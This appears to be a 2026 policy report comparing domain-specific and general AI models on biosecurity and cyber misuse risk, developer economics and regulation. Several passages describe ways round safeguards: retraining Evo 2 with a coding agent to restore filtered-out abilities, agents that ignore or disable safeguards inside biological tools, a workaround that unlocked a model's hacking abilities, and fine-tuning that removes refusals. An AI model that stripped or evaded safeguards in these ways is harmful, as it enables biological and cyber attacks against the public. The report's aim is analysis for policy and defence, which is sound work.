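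RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* places 13 of the 57 tools (23%) in its highest class, "Red", and another 15 in "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that 82.5% of all 57 tools had at least one open component.

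The researchers picked the 57 tools for their advanced abilities and variety, so the 23% doesn't apply to all 1,131. Availability also seems to count towards the score, which would make an open tool more likely to reach the highest class. A tool's dangerous capabilities had no correlation with how easy it was to obtain. Google DeepMind restricts its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers, but there is no sign that developers in general hold back their more dangerous tools. The Safety Report also cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

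### What the makers of Evo 2 left out

Evo 2 is one of the few powerful biological models whose developers built in a safeguard before publishing it. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, made it with NVIDIA and several universities. They trained it on nine trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). As a safeguard, they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

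Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that this omission made the model worse at predicting human viruses. When the team tested whether it could generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". By March 2026, users had downloaded Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times.

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that further training restored some of the ability a model lacked because data on viruses had been left out of its original training. The improvement carried over to close relatives of the viruses in the new training data, but much less to distant ones. The correlation between the model's predictions about mutations and laboratory results also rose, but only from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect. Leaving out the data was therefore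 a weak safeguard, though the ability that further training restored was also limited.

Righetti and colleagues then asked whether a general coding agent would make such a barrier easier to remove. One of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to reproduce an earlier team's result in a weekend, and Claude never refused. The retrained model's improvement on viruses outside its training data wasn't statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues think the misuse risk from Evo 2 is probably low, because other public models already do better. They are more worried about stronger models that may come with the same kind of protection.

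Filtering worked much better in the small language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, so a developer might still make filtering durable. But the Claude Code experiment shows that the safety of a published domain model can depend on what general agents are able to do to it.

### How much general models help novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest randomised trial of its kind. Novices worked in a real laboratory with or without language models. Those with the models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group finished it that the trial could have missed a real difference. The models seemed to help people start tasks and get further through them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because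 manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

Language models seem to help novices more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people without scientific backgrounds answered questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did coding and agent tasks. NTI, a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear threats, says the early trials show substantial help with computational biology but not yet with hands-on laboratory tasks.

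The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. Newer models are better at planning and troubleshooting, so the finding that models made no difference may no longer hold. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, frontier models matched or outperformed biologists with PhDs on well-documented technical steps. Their results were mixed on tasks that needed creativity, and they couldn't complete the whole process. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that agents still struggle with manual work and unclear physical results, so they mainly help groups that already have money and automated equipment.

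General models may also be starting to give experts new abilities. Anthropic tested its Mythos-class models, its most capable group at the time, on a prediction task from gene-therapy research that could also have harmful uses. Anthropic says they outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. This is one company's result on one fairly simple task, but it weakens the idea that only domain models can extend what experts can do.

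An attacker can also use both kinds of model together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, warns that agents can help people select and operate design tools that once needed an expert. It also reports that agents may ignore or disable safeguards inside the tools. If demand from laboratories leads developers to publish better design tools, a person with a general agent gains access to those tools too, even if the laboratories have stopped using general agents.

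### A general model makes the jump in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, the largest recent jump in dangerous ability came from a general model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes it as a general-purpose language model. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar help. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports that the programme began with about 50 partners and later added about 150 more organisations. Anthropic said the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

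Anthropic's Mythos appears to be a general model. Trump and colleagues write that Anthropic developed it specifically to find software flaws, which would make it a good example of a dangerous domain model. But in June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, and promoted it for financial analysis, scientific research and ordinary programming. Repairing code takes much of the knowledge that an attacker needs, so it would be hard to build a model that excelled at programming but had no ability to hack.

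Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as some people suspected. It distinguishes discovery, which is finding a weakness in a program, from exploitation, which is working out how to use that weakness to make the program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

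The improvement in discovery is harder to measure. In May 2026 the number of serious flaws from 21 major organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Project Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws partly because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. Restricting the best general model may therefore do more to prevent people from exploiting flaws than from finding them.

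### Safeguards and vetted users

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. The classifiers also cover attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into another model. Anthropic deliberately made them broad, so that most biology and chemistry questions went to Opus 4.8, but they affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

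The company also keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from businesses. That lets it look for attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that checks one request at a time might miss.

Customers with a good reason to need the blocked abilities can get a different version of the same model. These were Anthropic's arrangements at launch:

| Version | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Intended users |
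|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | On | On | Any customer |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Off | On | Glasswing partners |
| Planned version for biologists | On | Off | A small number of vetted researchers |

A security team that moves from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 gets a product for its own field, but the underlying model is just as general and the product is more dangerous if misused. OpenAI also has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and Epoch AI's data include GPT-5.5-Cyber, which seems from its name to be a version of the general GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's review concentrates on frontier models, so it can't show how a small model trained only for security work would compare.

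Vetting can work for biological models too. Trump and colleagues describe Rosalind Biodefense, through which OpenAI gives trusted developers and government partners access to its life-science models. NTI has proposed a similar system for biological tools, with stricter checks on users as the risk rises. A design tool that runs on its developer's servers and is open only to vetted users could be much safer than one that anyone can download, even if the two models are identical. But choosing whom to trust is difficult. Trump and colleagues warn that Glasswing relied on large companies with strong security teams, whereas the people who could reduce biological risks are scattered across hospitals, universities and public-health laboratories in many countries.

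### One company changes models

Suppose an insurer replaces Claude Fable 5 with a claims model that a supplier post-trained from Kimi K3. The insurer runs the new model on its own machines.

Most of the insurer's staff would never have misused either model, but switching from Fable 5 to Kimi K3 could make misuse easier for the few who might. Kimi K3 may be worse at hacking, but if an employee had asked Fable 5 for help with an attack, Opus 4.8 would normally have answered instead, with its own safeguards. So it is fairer to compare Opus 4.8 and its safeguards with Kimi K3 after training that may have weakened its refusals. The insurer can add its own filters and keep its own logs, and it knows its employees better than Anthropic does. But it is less likely to have specialists who can recognise the early stages of a cyberattack in those logs.

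The insurer's purchase of a claims model changes nothing for outsiders, who could already download Kimi K3 and still can. CFG's *Beyond the binary* points out that nobody can contain open-weight models after release and that users can modify them to get around their safeguards. Outsiders would gain something new only if the supplier published its trained version. A claims model might help with fraud, but a security or virology model could do much more harm.

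Once the insurer switches to a domain model, Anthropic no longer sees the insurer's requests. If someone stole an employee's password and tried to use Fable 5 for an attack, Anthropic might have noticed the same pattern in other customers' accounts, whereas the insurer can see only its own traffic. The switch does have the small benefit that the thief can no longer reach Fable 5 through this account, though they could steal a different one.

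Anthropic also loses little of its ability to monitor misuse while most attackers still want the strongest hosted model, because Anthropic can watch them there. That loss would matter much more if attackers moved to open-weight models, which they might do as those models improve, regardless of what insurers buy.

So this switch barely changes misuse risk in the world, and it may slightly raise the risk inside the company. The switch would do more to reduce misuse risk if the insurer had been using a general model without safeguards, or if the supplier hosted the claims model and monitored its use. A small model that only estimated the cost of a claim would be better still, since it could do almost nothing harmful if misused.

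### When hosted safeguards fail

Hosted models are safer only if their safeguards work, and testers have repeatedly found ways around them. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a programme that paid outsiders for finding weaknesses. They found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

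Soon after the release, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked Fable 5's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The model had refused every harmful single request in an outside partner's test, even when the testers used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The workaround shows that a good score against known techniques is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

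Claude Code failed in a different way when it agreed to help retrain Evo 2. The work looked like ordinary programming, so nobody had to get around a safeguard. Righetti and colleagues recommend that developers test for this, but a classifier strict enough to block such work might also block much legitimate research.

Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Detection also lets a provider limit how many times a person can try. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent. A person who can try 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 2%, or 18% if the person uses ten accounts. Nobody counts the attempts on a downloaded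 model, so this limit doesn't apply there.

This arithmetic makes hosted models look safer than they are in one respect. Someone who finds a workaround can share it, and other people may then succeed on their first attempt. The provider has to discover the workaround and repair the safeguard quickly.

While Fable 5 was withdrawn in June, Anthropic added safeguards against cyber misuse, and the government then lifted its export controls, according to MeriTalk. A developer that finds a similar problem in an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it can't make people delete the old one.

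The shutdown also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the Trump administration's approach to controlling powerful AI volatile. A hospital or bank that fears losing a model overnight has a good reason to prefer open weights, which no provider can switch off. The ability to shut down hosted models makes them easier to control, but it could also push some careful buyers towards open-weight models.

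Restricting a model also helps only until attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Glasswing's partners used it to find and repair software flaws. Trump and colleagues note that assessing a biological risk may take weeks or months, and that defences to prepare include diagnostic tests, treatments and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. A delay long enough to repair a web browser could be much too short to assess a biological risk and prepare these defences.

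## Would AI companies slow their general models if buyers left?

If hospitals, law firms, banks and laboratories moved to domain models, AI companies would probably release their next general models a few months late at most, and possibly on time. A lost sale reduces a developer's margin (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) by slightly less than the lost revenue, because the developer no longer has to run the model for that customer. The developer must then spend less on research compute, cut something else, or cover the gap with investors' money. Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic published enough figures to roughly estimate these effects.

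### Anthropic's revenue and research compute

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. That left about 85 cents of every dollar for research, staff and everything else. When a customer leaves, Anthropic therefore loses much more in revenue than it saves in serving costs.

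Reports differ on how much Anthropic spent on research compute. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for the computing and infrastructure behind future models. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a lower figure for all of the company's computing, including computing that serves customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the total served customers. Subtracting the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers leaves about $6.5 billion for research compute. Kahn's $9.7 billion may include other research costs, such as salaries.

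Customers can leave easily. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many contracts let them use less or cancel with little or no notice.

Hospitals and law firms probably account for only a small part of this revenue. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The venture-backed finance companies are more likely to be payments start-ups than large banks. If the other 99% of businesses left, the two developers would keep 80% of their revenue.

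Spending by department is similarly concentrated. In October 2026, engineering accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify, and customer support for 13.3%. All other departments combined, including legal, finance and research, accounted for about 15%.

### A worked example

Suppose that half of all spending outside engineering moves to domain models, and that Anthropic's revenue is divided between departments in the same way as spending on Ramp. That would be a very large shift. The effect on the first half of 2026 would have been roughly this:

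1. Spending outside engineering is 28% of the total, so Anthropic loses 14% of its revenue, or $2.3 billion.
2. It saves 14% of its serving costs, or $0.3 billion, so its margin falls by $1.9 billion.
3. If it takes the whole $1.9 billion out of research compute, that falls by about 30%. Using the $9.7 billion figure instead, the cut would be 20%.

To convert the cut into a delay, let *g* be the factor by which research compute grows each year, and let *c* be the share that the developer cuts. Research compute then reaches any given level later than it otherwise would have, by

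delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *c*)) / ln(*g*)

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. With *g* = 4, a 30% cut causes a delay of about three months, and a 20% cut about two. If compute only doubled each year, the 30% cut would cause a delay of six months, because the developer would take longer to make up the difference.

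The formula assumes that only compute determines when a better model arrives, but researchers also find ways to get more from the same compute, and a company with less of it may look harder for them. The formula also assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate after the cut, so Anthropic would stay three months behind its original schedule without falling further behind each year.

The result depends heavily on which buyers move. In this table all the lost margin comes out of research compute, and *g* is 4.

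| Spending that moves to domain models | Revenue lost in six months | Cut to research compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of spending outside engineering | $0.5 billion | 6% | 2 weeks |
| Half of spending outside engineering and customer support | $1.2 billion | 16% | 1.5 months |
| Half of spending outside engineering | $2.3 billion | 30% | 3 months |
| A quarter of engineering spending | $2.9 billion | 38% | 4 months |
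| Half of spending outside engineering and a quarter of engineering spending | $5.2 billion | 68% | 10 months |
| Half of all spending | $8.1 billion | Over 100% | None can be calculated |

If half of all spending moved, Anthropic would lose $6.9 billion of margin, more than its whole budget for research compute, so it would have to find some of the money elsewhere.

Moving a quarter of engineering spending to narrow models would cause a longer delay than moving half of all other spending. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note by a financial research firm, warns that the company's revenue base would narrow if business coding split up among specialised tools. Software companies' buying choices could therefore do more to slow general AI than hospitals' could. But most specialised coding models now on sale are built from general open-weight models, so switching to them would take revenue from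 Anthropic without making the systems in use much narrower.

The example also assumes that none of the lost money comes back, which is unlikely when companies like Harvey still pay for frontier models.

### Would the loss reach research?

Anthropic could cover the loss in the example, $1.9 billion every six months, from its reserves for more than 30 years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its share sale then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Only part of this went to Anthropic, because existing shareholders were also selling and the company receives nothing from their sales (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). If Anthropic used its cash to keep research compute unchanged, the departing buyers would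 cause no delay.

However, Anthropic has already committed to spend far more money than it has. Its October filing disclosed at least $475 billion in future cloud computing purchases, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the total was $895.4 billion a week later, most of it for computing. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that this leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for compute. Rijo describes the commitments as covering the next two decades, which averages about $45 billion a year. Anthropic earned roughly $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

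In the short run, these commitments could cause lost sales to speed up research. Anthropic owes much of the money however little its customers use, so it still has to pay for a customer's chips after that customer leaves. In the worked example, 14% of the serving capacity becomes free. If Anthropic covered the lost margin with cash and gave those chips to its researchers, research compute would rise by about 5%, enough to bring the next model forward by about two weeks. This assumes the chips suit both serving and research.

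Anthropic might instead stop renting some chips. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If customers left, it would presumably let the most expensive contracts lapse first. It would then save more than the average cost of serving those customers, and would cut research by less than in the example.

New customers might also replace the old ones, but how quickly depends on how fast the company is growing. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters, and at that rate it would make up a 14% loss in five weeks. But Kharazian found that spending on Anthropic's tokens among Ramp's customers grew by only 0.5% in October, and at that rate it would take two and a half years. Ramp's customers aren't representative, and one month is a short period, but a company that is barely growing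 would be hurt much more by losing a few industries than Anthropic would have been in the summer.

### OpenAI depends more on investors

OpenAI's customers pay for a much smaller share of its research. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In the first quarter of 2026, its gross profit, roughly the margin used in the worked example, was $2.2 billion, while it spent $8.6 billion on research and development (张, 2026, *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*).

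If OpenAI had lost 14% of its sales that quarter, its gross profit would have fallen by about $0.3 billion, or 3.6% of its research spending. Cutting research spending by that full amount would cause a delay of about ten days, if research compute fell by the same percentage and *g* was 4. OpenAI's revenue has since grown to $10 billion in the third quarter, but its adjusted operating loss was still larger, at $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

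Google and Meta depend even less on selling models, because advertising brings in most of their money. Google could keep developing Gemini even if no hospital or law firm ever bought it. A shift by buyers to narrow models would therefore affect Anthropic most, and might mainly change which company has the best general model.

### Could lost buyers frighten investors?

The worked example could greatly understate the delay if investors reacted badly. Investors value AI companies mainly on expected future revenue. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending on compute, and could struggle to pay if demand for its products is close to saturation. If hospitals and banks showed that they could do without general models, investors might conclude that other industries would follow.

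OpenAI seems more exposed than Anthropic because it hasn't yet sold shares to the public. It filed confidentially to do so in June, with a target valuation of more than $1 trillion. In a hypothetical offering, selling 8% of the company at a $1 trillion valuation would raise $80 billion. If nervous investors valued it at $700 billion, the same stake would raise $56 billion. The $24 billion difference is more than four times what OpenAI would lose in a year if 14% of its third-quarter revenue disappeared.

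A shortage of capital could also slow the growth of compute, which would delay general models more than a one-time cut would. If research compute tripled each year instead of quadrupling, the developer would fall another two and a half months behind its original schedule every year.

One AI company's financial trouble could spread to companies that had lost no customers. In *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, Wheatley (2026) warns that if OpenAI couldn't meet its contracts, the share prices of suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle could fall sharply. Data-centre builders might then find it harder to borrow. Chips already running would probably become cheaper to rent, though, which would help any developer that still had money.

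So far investors have tolerated disappointing news. Nolan reports that before its shares went on sale, Anthropic disclosed that quarterly growth had slowed from 144% to 47%, that it had made an operating loss, and that price cuts and discounts had cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The sale was still the largest in history, and the shares opened 34% above the offer price but lost more than half of that gain by the afternoon. This is only moderate evidence of how investors would react if buyers left, because a company that grows by 47% in three months isn't losing its customers. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the start-up Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing.

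Investors' demands could also change what a developer works on. After Anthropic's plans to go public became known, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that the company would prioritize its coding agent's cost efficiency over greater capability in the near term. Losing customers would add to that pressure.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that it would not slow down if buyers left. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes the company's goal as millions of autonomous collaborators on assignments that last for weeks. A company with these beliefs would probably cut almost anything else before research. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from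 $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in the third quarter, which shows no sign of restraint, although $2 billion of that came from matching employees' donations. The company has not been public long enough to show whether shareholders will change its priorities.

### What medicines suggest about market size

Economists have studied a similar question in medicine, where companies choose which diseases to work on. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used changes in the age of the US population to study how market size affects innovation. As baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take expanded, and the market for young people's drugs shrank. Companies could not have caused these changes by inventing better drugs, so the comparison helps to separate the market's effect on innovation from innovation's effect on the market.

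Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs of that type. This ratio of about 4, called an elasticity, is very high. Pierre Dubois and colleagues later estimated an elasticity of only 0.23 in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015).

If a market shrinks by 14%, an elasticity of 4 implies about 45% fewer new products, while an elasticity of 0.23 implies only about 3% fewer. Even if AI behaved exactly like medicine, this research would not show whether general models would slow down slightly or a great deal.

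AI also differs from medicine in ways that mostly make a large effect on general models less likely. A company can sell a heart drug only to people with heart disease, but it can sell a general model to programmers, hospitals and schools at once, so losing one group removes only that group's share of the reward for building the model. Acemoglu and Linn's result is a better guide to which specialised products developers will build. If law firms spend more on legal AI, companies will probably build more of it, as Harvey has done.

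Domain models are also built on general ones, so a larger market for legal models creates demand for strong open-weight bases such as Kimi K3. Developers of these bases may earn little from that demand directly, but the bases' popularity among companies like Harvey gives developers a reason to keep developing them.

Finally, current sales are a weaker guide to spending for AI developers than for drug companies. A drug company can reasonably estimate how many people have heart disease, but AI developers and their investors are betting on markets that hardly exist yet, and some fear that a rival will reach them first.

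### Where the lost demand could go

A developer that loses hospitals and law firms as customers would try to find other uses for its models and chips. Some forms of this displacement restore the use of general agents, some restore the money for developing them, and a few do both.

Price cuts are likely to restore usage more than revenue. 张 reports that in late July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and of the smaller Luna by 80%. To earn the same revenue from each model, it would have to sell 25% more Terra tokens and five times as many Luna tokens. OpenAI's total revenue rose by almost 50% in the third quarter. According to Dina, Bloomberg attributes the rise to price cuts, new models and a bigger push into agents, so it isn't clear how much the cuts alone added.

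If a developer cut its prices after losing some hospitals as customers, other businesses could afford to run more agents. Total use of general agents might then rise, while the developer earned less from each one. In that case, the hospitals' decision would have reduced the money for development but done harm by increasing use elsewhere.

New types of buyer can also appear quickly. Customer support's share of classified spending on Ramp grew by more than 12 percentage points in four months, from 0.8% in June 2026. That is close to the 14% of revenue that Anthropic loses in the worked example. Kharazian expects many of these buyers to choose fast, cheap models over the most capable ones, so they may bring in lower margins than the customers they replace. A developer could also look for buyers in other countries, where hospitals and law firms may have made different choices.

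AI companies can also sell specialised products themselves, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT for Healthcare. If buyers who want specialised AI choose these products, the developer of the general model loses no revenue and may earn more if hospitals pay extra for the medical version.

A developer can respond to a strong domain model by training its general model on the same kind of work. The chips that trained Harvey's Tenet cost roughly $1.1 million, by the earlier estimate. Anthropic could pay for the chips for 50 such runs, each in a different field, with less than 1% of what it spent on research compute in six months, though experts to write the tasks would cost more.

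Domain models could then make general models better. If Harvey shows that lawyers will pay for an agent that checks every contract in a folder, other developers have a reason to buy or write tasks that teach this skill. Harvey has also published Legal Agent Bench, which helps those developers see what lawyers want. And if training on long legal tasks improves work in other fields, as it seemed to do for Beam, general models could get better in those fields too.

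Developers can also use the freed chips themselves, without finding another customer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Rijo reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus warns the company may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". As these internal agents become more useful, a developer gains more by giving them chips that once served hospitals.

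It is unclear whether AI's help with research makes a cut in research compute more or less important. If AI helped researchers enough for their effective compute to grow tenfold each year, a 30% cut would cause a delay of less than two months, instead of three. But a developer with less compute could run fewer research agents, so it would make fewer of the discoveries that speed up later work, and the delay could grow. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies report how they divide their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. If developers published these figures regularly, outsiders could check what happened to research after a large group of customers left.

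## Can purchasing rules and laws make a shift reduce risk?

Purchasing rules could make a shift to domain models safer for the organisations that buy them, mainly by limiting what the models are permitted to do. Current laws help less. EU law classifies models largely by how much computing was used to train them, medical-device law depends on what a product's maker says it is for, and the US arrangements of June 2026 depend on a model's hacking ability. None of these would normally require a company that post-trains a legal model to test what the model can do in other fields.

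### What counts as a general-purpose model in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with about a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that many operations.

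The Act sets a second threshold, for the most advanced models, at 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption, but not by pointing to safeguards it has added.

The guidelines include these examples:

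| Model | Training operations | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad internet text | 10²⁴ | Probably |
| Language model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | No |
| Model that only plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No |
| Model that only simulates weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No |

WeatherNext would therefore fall outside these rules however much computing Google used. The small filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with about 2.3 × 10²² operations would probably fall outside too, although the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. The law imposes less on genuinely narrow models, which gives developers a small reason to build them.

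### A law firm post-trains Kimi K3

Most models for legal work start from a general-purpose model, so the rule on modifying models matters more. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its "provider", the company legally responsible for it, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

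Suppose a European law firm post-trains Kimi K3 for its own work, using as much computing as Harvey used on Tenet:

1. Harvey used about 220,000 chip-hours. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, that makes 220,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵, or about 8 × 10²³ operations.
2. If Moonshot used 10²⁵ operations to train Kimi K3, a third of that is 3.3 × 10²⁴.
3. The firm used only about a quarter of that limit, so it does not become the provider.

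Both the chip speed and Moonshot's total are assumptions, but the firm would exceed the threshold only if training Kimi K3 had taken less than about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The result could be different if the firm could neither find out nor estimate how much computing Moonshot had used. In that case, the guidelines set a fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. The same training would be well under the first limit but 24 times over the second.

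Keeping the model in-house would not necessarily exempt the firm. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others, which could easily include legal advice. A firm that became the provider would mostly have to document its own changes and training data, but if the base model had systemic risk, the firm would also take on the systemic-risk duties.

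The amount of computing used in post-training is a poor measure of how much it changes a model. A study by He and colleagues made a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests by training it on 100 harmless-looking examples, which takes almost no computing. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* makes a similar point about compute thresholds in general and recommends adding tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after post-training. The Commission concedes that few modifications now meet its one-third test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

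The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Moonshot still has duties for Kimi K3 if it offers the model in the EU, but it can't test a version that a law firm trained and keeps on its own machines.

### Approval by intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, as Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains. EU device law also depends on the maker's intention, and *Emerging shadow health systems* argues that companies can use disclaimers and product descriptions to stay outside that law.

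Approval gives a hospital evidence that a product works for its stated purpose, but that evidence can be weak. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* cites an investigation that found fewer than one in five FDA-cleared AI devices had multi-site or prospective evaluations. Even a thorough review of a model that reads scans would provide little evidence about whether it could also write malware, or whether medical training had made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

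Medical device law may still favour domain models in one way. Before a product goes on sale, its maker can agree a plan with the FDA that covers which changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* points out that such a plan requires a documented training and update process, which the developers of closed, hosted models often don't reveal. A supplier that controls its own model can more easily promise that the model won't change without warning.

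Recent FDA policy, by contrast, lets more clinical software avoid review. Software that advises clinicians can fall outside device rules if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency also said it would ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the FDA commissioner presented the changes as promoting AI innovation, although the guidance never specifically mentions AI.

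The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk *systems*, such as risk management and human oversight. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that these duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. Medical devices stay under the full rules. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a product that its maker presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the maker excludes the high-risk uses. The maker of a general assistant can therefore avoid these duties by changing its documents, without narrowing the model.

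Hospitals can also take on duties themselves. *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology* warns that a clinic which modifies a general model, or runs one in-house, may become the provider of an AI system. The European hospital that built its assistant on Qwen3 could be a provider even though it never changed Qwen3's parameters.

### The US measures of June 2026

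President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out a mandatory licence.

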